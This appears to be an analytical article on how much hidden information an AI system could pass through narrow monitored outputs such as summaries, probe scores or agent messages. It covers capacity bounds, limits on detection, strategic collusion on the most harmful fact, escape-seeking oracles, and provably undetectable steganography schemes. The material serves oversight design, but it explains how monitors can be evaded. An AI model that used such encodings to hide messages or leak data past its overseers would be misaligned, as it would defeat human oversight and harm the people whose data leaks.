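# How Much Hidden Information Can Pass Through Narrow Monitored Channels

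## The sender, the receiver and the monitor

Hidden communication is an old subject in computer security and cryptography. It involves a sender whose message has an approved purpose, a receiver who uses the message, and a monitor between them who tries to stop anything else from getting through. Hiding the existence of a message, rather than only its meaning as cryptography does, is called steganography. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence because developers often let an AI system reach other systems or people only through a narrow output, such as a short summary or a single score, and want to know how much unapproved information could still pass. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from information theory and two thought experiments, one about a bill and one about letters from prison.

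### The bill and the prison letters

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer's program that hands confidential data to a service program owned by someone else on the same computer. The service's owner gets a copy of the customer's bill. Access controls can stop the service from writing into the owner's files or sending the owner messages, but the service can still choose the amount of the bill so that its last digits encode part of the customer's data, which an owner who knows the code can read.

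Lampson estimated that if the system restricts the form of bills, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate it, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer, not the service, determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the charge from published prices, and the service may only accept or refuse it, as with a purchase order. Enforcing this across a whole system can take substantial resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who will tolerate some leakage: leave a channel open and bound its capacity. A narrow monitored channel applies this alternative.

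Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and reserved "covert" for paths not meant for communication at all, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Later writers often call both covert. The channels discussed here are legitimate in Lampson's sense, since the overseer wants the message sent and so cannot simply close the path.

A decade later, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem, which he presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through a warden. The warden reads every letter and passes on only what looks innocent, but also hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept these terms because they cannot plan an escape without letters, so they must hide the plan in text that the warden reads.

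According to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, Simmons used the story as a cover to interest academics in an arms control problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls a 1978 proposal to let the Soviet side verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme relied on digital signatures, which turned out to have room for hidden data, a couple of bits at first and potentially a couple of hundred by 1998. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so even a couple of bits was a concern.

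*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest version of the trick, in which two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same approved message. The sender chooses which one to send. The monitor decrypts it and finds the expected text. The receiver finds the same text but also notes which ciphertext arrived, so the sender's choice conveys one extra yes-or-no answer.

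### Watching and interfering

The sender writes the message, the receiver uses it, and the monitor oversees what passes between them. A passive monitor only reads messages, while an active monitor may also rewrite, restrict or delay them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", prompting the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change preserved the news but destroyed whatever the exact word had signalled, and the reply revealed that the word had mattered.

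*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a modern monitor, a filter for the messages sent by a company's AI agents (language models that act through software tools). The filter can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel each message. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send anything, and that rewording the message can't remove that bit.

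Three cases will serve as examples throughout.

In the first, a language model has to summarise a document, and four different wordings would all be faithful and unremarkable. If the receiver has a numbered list of the four, the model's choice of wording also conveys a message. Simmons's example works the same way, but with two equivalent ciphertexts instead of four wordings.

Another case is the probe score. A probe is a small model that takes a neural network's internal activity as input and outputs a number for some property, such as how deceptive a passage is. Suppose an overseer lets only that number, say 0.73, reach another system. The score should depend only on deceptiveness, but the network's activity also reflects many other things, and the score may vary with those too.

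The last is a short message from one agent to another. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant on a user's device that has access to emails and health records and hands a routine task to an agent in the cloud. Someone may have tampered with the assistant or planted instructions in a document it processes. In the paper's test, the sender has an incident record and must tell the receiver which of 16 routes the incident should take. The record also contains administrative details that routing does not need, and the hidden information is one yes-or-no fact about those details.

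### Counting in bits

The unit of information used here is the bit, as defined in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). Shannon measured the uncertainty of a random choice by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum is over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Four equally likely summaries have an entropy of two bits, since two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the one chosen. The entropy of a choice among n options is at most log₂ n, which it reaches only when all are equally likely. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a model used its four summaries with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would be 1.75 bits.

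Entropy measures the uncertainty about what the sender put in. Mutual information measures how much of it gets across, and equals that entropy minus the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has seen what came out. In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and noise flips one in a hundred. The receiver is left with 81 bits per second of uncertainty, so the rate is 919 bits per second. Subtracting only the ten flipped digits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which ten they are. If noise flips half the digits, the mutual information is zero, because the receiver would get just as many right by tossing a coin.

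The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any way of using it can achieve. Shannon proved that suitable codes can send information at any rate below capacity with arbitrarily rare errors, and that no code can do so above capacity. Lampson applied this to security and concluded that if a program has any effect, however faint, on something the program's owner can observe, some code can use that effect to send information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

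An active monitor can add the noise itself. Suppose it replaces a random half of all summaries with one chosen uniformly at random from the same four, and the receiver cannot tell which were replaced. The intended summary then arrives five times in eight, and each of the others one time in eight. This cuts the capacity by more than three quarters, from 2 bits per summary to about 0.45.

### Telling two senders apart

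A passive monitor must decide whether the messages it observes come from an honest sender. The natural baseline is the cover distribution, which gives the probability that an honest sender would produce each possible message. Suppose an honest model uses each of the four summaries 25% of the time, and a tampered one uses the first 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, here 0.15. In the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, Tulsiani (2025) explains that it is the right measure for a single message because no test can have a gap between its rates of true and false alarms larger than this distance. The best test in this case raises the alarm whenever the first summary appears. It flags the tampered model 40% of the time and the honest one 25% of the time, a gap of 15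 points.

Monitors usually see many messages, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence more convenient. It is D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is a message's probability under the tampered sender and q its probability under the honest one. It measures the average evidence per message, in bits, that a tampered sender gives a monitor who knows both distributions. For the four summaries, it is 0.078 bits. Divergences add for independent messages, so a hundred summaries give 7.8 bits. If the tampered sender ever uses a message that an honest one never would, the divergence is infinite, because seeing that message once proves tampering.

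By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least (2/ln 2) times the square of the total variation, so a small divergence guarantees that even the best test does poorly. Tulsiani uses this to show that telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with 90% reliability for either coin, takes at least 3,200 tosses. Halving the bias quadruples that minimum. A sender that only slightly favours certain messages can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

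All this assumes that the monitor knows the cover distribution, which is often untrue for language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out a circularity in the case of models' written reasoning. Estimating what innocent reasoning looks like requires a sample of it, but nobody can collect that sample without already being able to tell which reasoning is innocent. Normal reasoning also differs a good deal from model to model.

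### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

How much a format could carry, how much can pass undetected, and how much a particular model has been shown to carry are different quantities, but people often quote a figure for one as if it determined another. The routing example shows how they differ.

In a simplified version that Pandey and colleagues analyse exactly, the message consists of the route and one extra two-valued field. There are 32 possible messages, so the format could carry 5 bits. Four of those bits encode the route, which the receiver is supposed to have. Even an honest message therefore has plenty of mutual information with the record, so mutual information is not the same as hidden information.

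The amount of information that can pass undetected depends on how honest senders behave. Suppose an honest sender fills the extra field by tossing a coin, while a tampered sender fills it with the private fact, which is true of half the records on every route. A monitor who sees every message, every receiver action and the true route finds the same distribution in both cases. The total variation and divergence between the two distributions are both zero, yet one full bit gets through. If the honest sender always set the field to 0, the monitor would detect the same substitution within a few messages, even though the format would allow just as many different messages.

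*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) holds that a sender can reduce the divergence from innocent behaviour only by giving up hidden throughput. The example also shows that this rule of thumb applies only when the sender wants to send more hidden information than the randomness in honest behaviour can conceal. Up to that limit, the sender can conceal the information without giving up any throughput.

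Pandey and colleagues tried to send one private bit through free-text routing messages written by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. The messages could run to 96 tokens (the word fragments in which such models write), which would have room for more than 900 bits even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens. A tampered sender got the bit through in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy fell from 98.90% to 98.60%. General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the method ranked a tampered message above an honest one 64.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and 97.2% of the time when it judged 16 messages together. A second sender, built to preserve the distribution of messages, still delivered the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and the same monitor performed close to chance against it.

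The result is a lower bound for this set-up, because the experiment offered only one bit to send. The tampering was in the software around the model, so the result is not evidence that the model would do this unprompted. Anwar and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that current models can themselves reason in simple codes when instructed to, but get worse as the task becomes more complex.

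### Why narrowing is attractive, and where it falls short

The format's limit is the only one of these quantities that holds regardless of how clever the sender is or how little the monitor knows about honest behaviour. A message with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits. Narrow channels are appealing because the overseer can work out this limit without understanding the model.

The limit applies to each message, though, so the total leak can grow with every message sent. Sixteen choices among four summaries can carry 32 bits. More seriously, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting the number of leaked bits may not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to favor the damaging parts of a customer's record, but a sender that can reason will work out which single fact would do the most harm. If the receiver can guess which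 fact that is, the sender only needs to transmit the value of that fact.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that the older reasoning still works if any one of three conditions holds: the sender does not reason strategically, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact. The argument is conceptual, so how often real systems fail all three conditions remains an empirical question. The third condition can be checked with arithmetic. A sender limited to one choice among four summaries needs 64 messages to leak a random 128-bit key, so an overseer who allows only ten gets real protection. But if the secret is whether a patient has a disease that affects one person in a hundred, its entropy is only 0.08 bits, and a single message with two possible values can reveal it.

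## How many bits a message format allows, and what few bits can do

A message with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information about what the sender knows. To see why, let S be everything the sender knows and Z be the message. Because mutual information is symmetric, the information Z carries about S equals H(Z) − H(Z|S), where H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the message that would remain for someone who knew everything the sender knows. H(Z|S) cannot be negative, so the mutual information is at most H(Z), which is at most log₂ N because Z has N possible values.

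The proof holds for any code the two parties use. Agreeing on a secret key beforehand doesn't let them send more information, because the key can change what each message means, but for any given key the receiver still has only N messages to tell apart.

| Format | Possible values | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or a refusal | 3 | 1.58 |
| One of four summaries | 4 | 2 |
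| One of 16 routes | 16 | 4 |
| Probe score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimals | 101 | 6.66 |
| One of four summaries, sent in any second of a given minute | 240 | 7.91 |
| Summary of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10²⁵⁰ | 830 |

The last row is so much larger because the message has fifty tokens, each a choice among 100,000 and so worth 16.6 bits. The total of 830 bits could hold six 128-bit encryption keys. This is an upper limit, since nearly all possible fifty-token strings are gibberish that no monitor would pass, and a plausible summary carries less. The probe score has a row only because it is rounded; noise and precision limit how many bits an unrounded score can carry.

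### Counting everything the receiver can see

The number of possible values depends on everything the receiver can observe, not just the wording of the message. Alternatives add to this number, and independent choices multiply it. If the sender of the four summaries may also refuse, the refusal is a fifth value and the limit rises from 2 bits to 2.32. Metere attributes a full bit to the choice of whether to send anything, which applies when the sender has no other choice to make.

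A message's timing can carry more hidden information than its wording. If the receiver can tell in which second of a minute the summary arrived, there are 60 times as many possible values. That adds 5.9 bits, nearly three times as many as the wording carries. A monitor can remove those bits by releasing every message at a fixed time.

Letting the sender vary a message's length adds little capacity when the sender can already choose the content freely. Ten four-way answers carry at most 20 bits, and letting the sender stop after any number of answers from none to ten raises that only to 20.4. When the content is otherwise fixed, small formatting choices can provide most or all of the capacity. An approved sentence that may end in zero to seven spaces carries 3 bits through the number of spaces.

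The count also covers only the channel the overseer has in mind. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides applying computer security to artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability in every area), mentions a program that accesses memory in a pattern that creates radio interference, which a modified phone nearby can pick up. The slides also list flaws in terminal software that could let a piece of text run a command on the reader's machine when it is displayed. A short output that exploits such a flaw may have a large effect even though it carries few bits.

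Repetition also multiplies the number of possible values, so the format's limit adds up across messages. T messages with N possible values each can carry at most T log₂ N bits in total. Other per-message figures do not add up this way. Pandey and colleagues work through a case in which the sender learns one fair private bit each round and an honest sender uses two messages with frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3. A tampered sender that keeps those frequencies exactly can pass at most 0.459 bits in one round. Doubling that gives 0.918 bits for two rounds, but the true maximum is 1.394 if the sender sees both private bits before sending anything, and 1.099 if it must send the first message before it learns the second bit. An overseer who measured one round and multiplied would therefore underestimate the leak. The format's limit for the two rounds is 2 bits, which is looser but still a valid upper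 bound.

### From bits to guesses

An overseer can't predict how much trouble a leak will cause from the number of bits alone. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures a leak by how much it helps an attacker. In the simplest case, the attacker gets one guess at the secret, and the secret's vulnerability is the probability that the best guess is right. Before the attacker sees any message, this is the probability of the secret's most likely value.

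If the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely records, a guess made without any message is right with probability 1/1,024. After one message with four possible values, the guess can depend only on which value arrived, so under any code the receiver would name at most four different records. The guess can succeed only if the secret is one of those four, so its probability of success is at most 4/1,024, or about 0.4%. A sender can reach this limit by dividing the records into four groups of 256 and sending the number of the group that contains the secret. A second message can narrow the candidates to 64, and further messages can narrow them to 16, 4 and then 1, so five messages identify the record.

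Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a message raises the chance that the best guess is correct. Here one message gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the same as the counting limit. Leakage never exceeds that limit, because a message with N possible values can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most a factor of N, even when some secrets are more likely than others.

Mutual information offers no comparable guarantee. Suppose a faulty filter outputs the record's number in full if it is one of a particular 128, and otherwise outputs "none". The mutual information is 1.42 bits, less than the 2 bits of the four-way message, yet the receiver guesses right 12.6% of the time, 32 times as often as with the four-way message. The mutual information is low because it averages the one run in eight that discloses the record completely with the seven that reveal almost nothing.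 The counting limit does reflect the greater risk, because the filter has 129 possible outputs and log₂ 129 is about 7 bits.

The 12.6% figure is an average. A receiver who sees a number knows the record for certain, while one who sees "none" still has 896 candidates. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) distinguishes between static and dynamic measures of leakage. A designer choosing a format needs a static measure, which gives the expected or worst-case leak over all runs. Someone whose record has just been sent will care about the dynamic measure, which gives the leak from the output that actually appeared.

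Measuring a leak by one guess at the whole secret also leaves out other kinds of attack. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) instead uses a function g(w, x), the attacker's gain from taking action w when the secret is x. The attacker takes the action with the highest expected gain, and the leak is how much the message raises that expected gain, as a ratio or a difference. The function can assign gains to a near miss, a correct guess at part of the secret or at some property of it, or success within several tries. For example, a thief with three tries at a four-digit PIN succeeds with probability 3/10,000, and a message with four possible values raises that to at most 12/10,000.

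Gain functions can account for harm that the one-guess measure misses. If a disease affects one person in a hundred, a yes-or-no message revealing a patient's diagnosis has a min-entropy leakage of only about 0.015 bits, because guessing "healthy" was already right 99% of the time. But the message can be valuable to an insurer who makes $2,000 on each healthy customer and loses $100,000 on each sick one. Without it, the insurer accepts everyone and expects to make $980 per applicant. With it, the insurer harms people with the disease by turning them away, and roughly doubles its expected profit to $1,980 per applicant.

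The factor-of-N rule extends to any attacker whose gains are never negative. The attacker picks an action for each of the N possible messages. The part of the expected gain that comes from one message cannot exceed what that action would earn if the attacker always took it, which is at most the best expected gain without any message. The N parts therefore add up to at most N times that gain. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) develops a family of measures around this kind of multiplicative increase. The insurer's profit slightly more than doubled with a two-valued message, which does not break the rule because the rule excludes attackers who can lose money.

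### Oracles that may only pick from a list

Proposals to make an AI system safe by restricting its output predate modern language models. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's problem to AI and proposed a confinement protocol that might delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites Yampolskiy for the strictest such policy, which is to ask a few multiple-choice questions so that the output has too few bits to contain hidden messages or tricks. The slides list this policy among expensive strategies.

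The main fear at the time was that a confined AI would persuade people to release it. People playing the AI in informal role-playing games had done this, and a superintelligence that could hold a conversation should do at least as well. A system that can only answer "yes" or "no" has few ways to persuade anyone.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to the design of an oracle, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants above all to escape, and that at least one of the things it could write would eventually lead to its release. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that contains no such output. In the extreme case, it gets one question and two possible answers. For more open questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message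 and allowing only shorter ones, though they don't say how to estimate it.

The design needs more than a short list. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles creates the same danger. Suppose the overseers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, all judged safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 pairs, and one of them may get both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if the overseers can check and reward the first half of the answer before they ask for the second.

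A short answer can also do harm without leaking anything. If an oracle picks the stock that will rise most next week from a list of 500, its answer carries less than 9 bits. Investors who see the answer may buy the stock and make the prediction come true, so the oracle partly determines the outcome it was asked to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't change when people learn the oracle's reply. Measuring leaked secrets would not detect this problem, because the oracle may have no secret to leak.

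All of this assumes that the reader is a human overseer who takes the answers at face value. Vetting a list of answers makes sense on that assumption, because "yes" is harmless if it means yes. If the reader is instead a second AI system that attaches another meaning to "yes", vetting the list will not reveal the hidden message.

### Spending one bit on the worst fact

Schroeder de Witt bases the strategic confinement argument on a receiver of that kind. The argument starts from Lampson's bill but puts the customer in a weaker position. The billing code is old, proprietary and too expensive to rewrite, so the customer cannot work out the charge and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. The only remaining guarantee is that the number of leaked bits cannot exceed the capacity of each bill times the number of bills.

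Suppose the service program and its owner can both reason, and know many of the same things about the world. Some facts about the customer will stand out to both as the ones worth having. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The program and its owner can therefore agree on which fact to send without exchanging a message. The bill has to carry only the fact's value, which may take a single bit.

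If a record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts and the receiver doesn't know which one to expect, the sender needs about 10 bits to identify the fact and 1 more to report its value. If the receiver already knows which fact to expect, 1 bit is enough. A 5-bit limit on the channel would therefore block a naive sender, which has to identify the fact, but leave more than enough room for a strategic sender that reports the fact the receiver expects.

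Schroeder de Witt distinguishes a guarantee about information, which limits how many bits the owner can recover, from a guarantee about harm, which limits the worst that can happen to the customer. Against a strategic sender, only the guarantee about information holds. A single bit can account for most of the damage from a disclosure if it reveals whether someone will default on a loan, belongs to a protected category or meets some security-sensitive criterion.

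An overseer can infer that a few bits will do little harm only by establishing one of the three conditions given earlier: the sender is not strategic, the parties cannot agree on a harmful fact to send, or the channel's capacity is below that fact's entropy. Some of these conditions are much harder to establish than others.

An auditor can read an ordinary program's code and see how it computes the bill. Learned agents have no complete specification to check against, so Schroeder de Witt considers it impractical to certify that such an agent is not strategic. That seems right for capable language models but much less clear for a small classifier with a fixed job.

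Whether two agents can settle on the same fact is an empirical question. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converged on salient conventions in coordination games, along with early work suggesting that success depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. This evidence makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't show that agents can both pick the most damaging item out of a real confidential record. A receiver with the wrong fact in mind learns nothing useful from the bit. Agreement would presumably be easiest for two copies of one model and harder for systems from different developers with no shared history.

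The capacity condition is severe for rare yes-or-no facts, though it seems to be the one an engineer can guarantee. To reduce the capacity of a yes-or-no answer below the 0.08 bits of the rare diagnosis by adding noise, a monitor would have to flip about 34% of answers at random. The receiver's estimated probability that a flagged patient is ill would then rise only from 1% to 1.9%. That is real protection, but honest answers would also be wrong about a third of the time. According to Schroeder de Witt, bounding harm from a strategic sender requires removing the channel, not just reducing it.

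Even a channel that meets the capacity condition can leak enough for a very good guess. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of entropy, so a 10-bit leak meets the condition. But those 10 bits can narrow 10,000 PINs to about ten, which raises a thief's chance of guessing the PIN in three tries from 0.03% to about 31%. Keeping capacity below the entropy only stops the receiver from learning the secret with certainty, so an overseer should ask for a margin and use the relevant gain function to calculate its size.

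### Is this only compression?

A sender and receiver who both know which fact matters have a codebook in advance, and good codebooks have always made messages short, so one could object that nothing here is new. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description of the mechanism and points out that classical confinement already allowed for arbitrary codes. The claimed novelty is that when the parties compress information, they choose what to keep based on its consequences.

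Even before language models, overseers could not safely assume that a few leaked bits would do little harm. A hostile programmer in 1973 could have instructed Lampson's service program to leak the customer's credit rating first. Learned agents make the assumption even harder to defend, because no person has to plan which fact to leak. A capable agent can read a record that nobody anticipated and work out which fact in it would do the most damage.

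The other reply is that gain functions already measure leaks by their consequences. They are general enough to do so. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) reports an earlier result that any measure of vulnerability satisfying a few basic axioms can be written as a gain function. An analyst who knows that the diagnosis is the dangerous fact can write down the insurer's gains and see that one bit is too many. Schroeder de Witt concedes this, and also that researchers in the field have studied adaptive attackers and games between attackers and defenders. The remaining difference is that in existing frameworks the analyst specifies the gain function beforehand, whereas strategic agents can choose to leak whichever fact has the greatest effect, using shared knowledge that the overseer may not have.

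The factor-of-N rule holds for every non-negative gain function, so the overseer need not guess which one the agents have in mind. The point above is fair in practice, but it overlooks this rule. A burglar who has time to search only one of a thousand houses for a hidden painting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it by guessing. One bit from an accomplice raises that chance to at most 2 in 1,000, however the two plan. For attacks like this, a limit on bits does limit harm relative to what the attacker could achieve by guessing.

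The rule fails when a wrong move can hurt the receiver. Suppose the burglar is considering a single house whose owner is home half the time, and getting caught is as bad as succeeding is good. Without information, breaking in has an expected gain of zero, so the burglar has no reason to try. One bit saying whether the owner is out lets the burglar break in only when the house is empty. The expected gain rises from zero to a positive amount, an increase that no finite multiple can describe. Schroeder de Witt's argument is most worrying in cases like this, where only uncertainty deterred the receiver. It is also worrying where the receiver could already do great harm by guessing, because one bit could double a large expected harm.

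Schroeder de Witt also argues that more capable monitors will not close the gap, because they would mostly get better at detecting messages and cutting capacity, while more capable agents get better at using the remaining capacity to do damage. This is a forecast without measurements behind it. It also leaves out what an overseer can do away from the channel, such as keeping the diagnosis from the sender, which cannot leak a fact it has no way of learning or inferring.

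### When the harm takes many bits

Ordinary capacity limits are enough to protect some secrets, even against a strategic sender. Schroeder de Witt grants that when harm is spread across many bits of a record, reducing a channel's capacity often brings that capacity below the entropy that matters, in which case the classical reasoning holds.

Copying a language model through a narrow channel takes a very large number of messages. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model in the routing experiment, has about 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 24 billion bits when stored at 16 bits each without compression. Sending them would take 12 billion four-way messages, or about 29 million 50-token summaries even if every bit of the format were usable. No single fact about the parameters is enough to reconstruct them all, so shared salience doesn't reduce the number of messages needed. An overseer can count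 the messages and stop the transfer long before the total becomes dangerous.

A cap on the number of answers protects a hospital's full list of diagnoses better than it protects any one patient's diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, each with an independent 1% chance of having a disease. The full list of diagnoses has an entropy of about 808 bits. Leaking it through four-way answers, at 2 bits each, would take about 400 answers, so a cap of twenty protects nearly all of it. A single 50-token summary, at 830 bits, could in principle carry a typical list. Even under the cap, the sender could choose to reveal a particular patient's diagnosis first.

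## How much can be hidden in messages that look entirely normal

The limits set by a format assume that the sender can send any allowed message as often as it likes. A sender that must also get past a passive monitor has less freedom, because its messages must appear with the frequencies the monitor expects of an honest sender. If they match those frequencies exactly, no test of the messages can tell the two senders apart. The sender can still hide some information, and the amount depends mainly on how much honest messages vary.

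### What counts as undetectable

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the usual definition of secure steganography in 1998. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) states it for a passive monitor who, like the sender and receiver, knows the cover distribution, meaning the distribution of normal messages. A scheme is ε-secure if the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(honest‖actual) between the cover distribution and the distribution of messages actually sent is below ε. It is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

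Here the honest distribution comes first, whereas earlier it came second. For the tampered model that uses one of four summaries 40% of the time, this order gives 0.072 bits instead of 0.078. If the value is zero in one order, it is also zero in the other.

Cachin also proposed a looser version for long sequences, which requires only that the divergence per message approach zero as the sequence grows. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object to calling this perfect. If the total divergence in bits equals the square root of the number of messages, for example, it is 10 bits after 100 messages and 1,000 bits after a million. The average falls from 0.1 to 0.001 bits per message, but the total evidence keeps growing, so a monitor who watches long enough will almost certainly catch the sender.

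Cachin's definition requires security even against a monitor with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) requires it only against monitors with realistic resources, and defines it through a game. The monitor knows the cover distribution and the sender's method, but not the secret key that the sender and receiver share. It chooses messages and submits them to a box, which either hides them in its output or ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length. The monitor then has to say which the box did. Its advantage is the gap between its rates of true and false alarms. The method is secure if no monitor with limited time and a limited number of requests can get more than a negligible advantage.

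In this version, the cover distribution describes whole sequences of messages, not just single ones. Hopper and colleagues give the example of network packets, which are numbered consecutively. A sender that used only odd-numbered packets would look suspicious even though each packet looked normal on its own.

They prove that secure hiding in this sense is possible exactly when two conditions hold. First, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, must exist. Cryptographers widely believe they do, and much of cryptography depends on it. Second, the sender must be able to draw samples of honest messages. Every sender needs this ability, because anyone who produces undetectable messages is already producing convincing samples. A language model has it automatically, since it can generate any number of honest messages. There is little doubt, then, that a language model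 can produce undetectable messages, so the useful question is how much hidden information they can carry.

### The entropy left once the task is fixed

Let R be the part of the sender's knowledge that the task requires, N the rest of what it knows, and Z the message. The hidden information is what Z reveals about N to someone who already knows R. It equals H(Z|R) − H(Z|R,N), where H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about the message once R is known, and H(Z|R,N) is the uncertainty that remains once N is known too. Since H(Z|R,N) cannot be negative, the hidden information is at most H(Z|R). A sender that perfectly imitates an honest sender on every task must send each message as often as the honest sender does, so both have the same H(Z|R).

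If a routing message contains only the route, the correct route determines the message. H(Z|R) is then zero, and the sender cannot hide any information without sometimes naming a wrong route. Adding the coin-toss field from the earlier routing example raises H(Z|R) to one bit.

The limit on hidden information in normal-looking messages can be far below what the format allows. Suppose an honest model chooses among four faithful summaries, using one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The format allows 2 bits per summary, but the entropy of the honest model's choice is only 0.24 bits, so a model that matches these frequencies exactly can hide at most 0.24 bits per summary.

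Any comparison with normal messages has to take the task into account. If the monitor checks only how often each route appears, a sender can misroute incidents and use the choice of route as a code. With sixteen equally common routes, each choice would carry 4 hidden bits, but the routing would be no more accurate than guessing.

For text, it is convenient to measure capacity per token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines capacity as the highest rate that a correct and secure scheme can sustain over many messages. If messages with hidden content perfectly imitate honest ones, the rate is at most the entropy of the messages divided by their average length. For example, if honest summaries average 50 tokens and have an entropy of 60 bits, the limit is 1.2 bits per token.

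These figures are averages, and the limit is lower for a sender that needs every message to deliver a fixed number of bits without error. In the earlier example, the four summaries have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their entropy is 1.75 bits. To send one of four equally likely values each time, the sender would have to reserve each summary for a single value, so the most common summary would appear at most a quarter of the time, when the monitor expects it half the time. The sender can therefore reliably deliver only one of two values, or 1 bit, per message. Hopper and colleagues prove the general form of this limit, which is the min-entropy of the honest messages, or −log₂ of the probability of the most likely one.

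The sender can still average 1.75 bits per message if some messages can carry more information than others. It could assign eight equally likely values to the four summaries, with four values sharing the most common summary, two sharing the next, and one for each of the two rare summaries. Each summary would then appear exactly as often as it normally does. The receiver learns 1 bit from the most common summary and 3 bits from a rare one.

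Hopper and colleagues found a further limit for a sender that can sample honest messages but doesn't know their probabilities. If its method has to work for any kind of cover, a sender that draws t samples for a block of messages cannot safely hide much more than log₂ t bits in that block. Hiding 20 bits in one block would take about a million samples. This limit need not apply to a language model, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

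### Fitting a secret to the messages

Entropy is an upper limit, and the sender may not reach it if the probabilities of the secrets don't match the honest frequencies of the messages well enough. A coupling can be used to work out how much the sender can hide. It is a joint distribution of two variables that leaves the distribution of each unchanged, like a table with a row for each secret and a column for each message. The row totals are the probabilities of the secrets, the column totals are the honest frequencies of the messages, and the sender may fill in the cells in any way that keeps those totals.

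Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider a sender who first uses a shared key to scramble the secret into random-looking digits. They prove that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between those digits and the honest messages. This holds because the monitor sees honest frequencies exactly when the columns keep their honest totals.

The mutual information of a coupling equals the entropy of the secret plus the entropy of the message minus the entropy of the whole table. The table's row and column totals fix the first two terms, so the table with the least entropy, called the minimum-entropy coupling, carries the most information.

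A small example shows how it works. Suppose an honest sender signs off with "Regards" two-thirds of the time and "Thanks" one-third of the time, and a tampered sender wants to reveal a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be either. If the sign-off ignored the fact, each row would split two to one and the receiver would learn nothing. The best table concentrates the probability in as few cells as possible:

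| Secret | "Regards" | "Thanks" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

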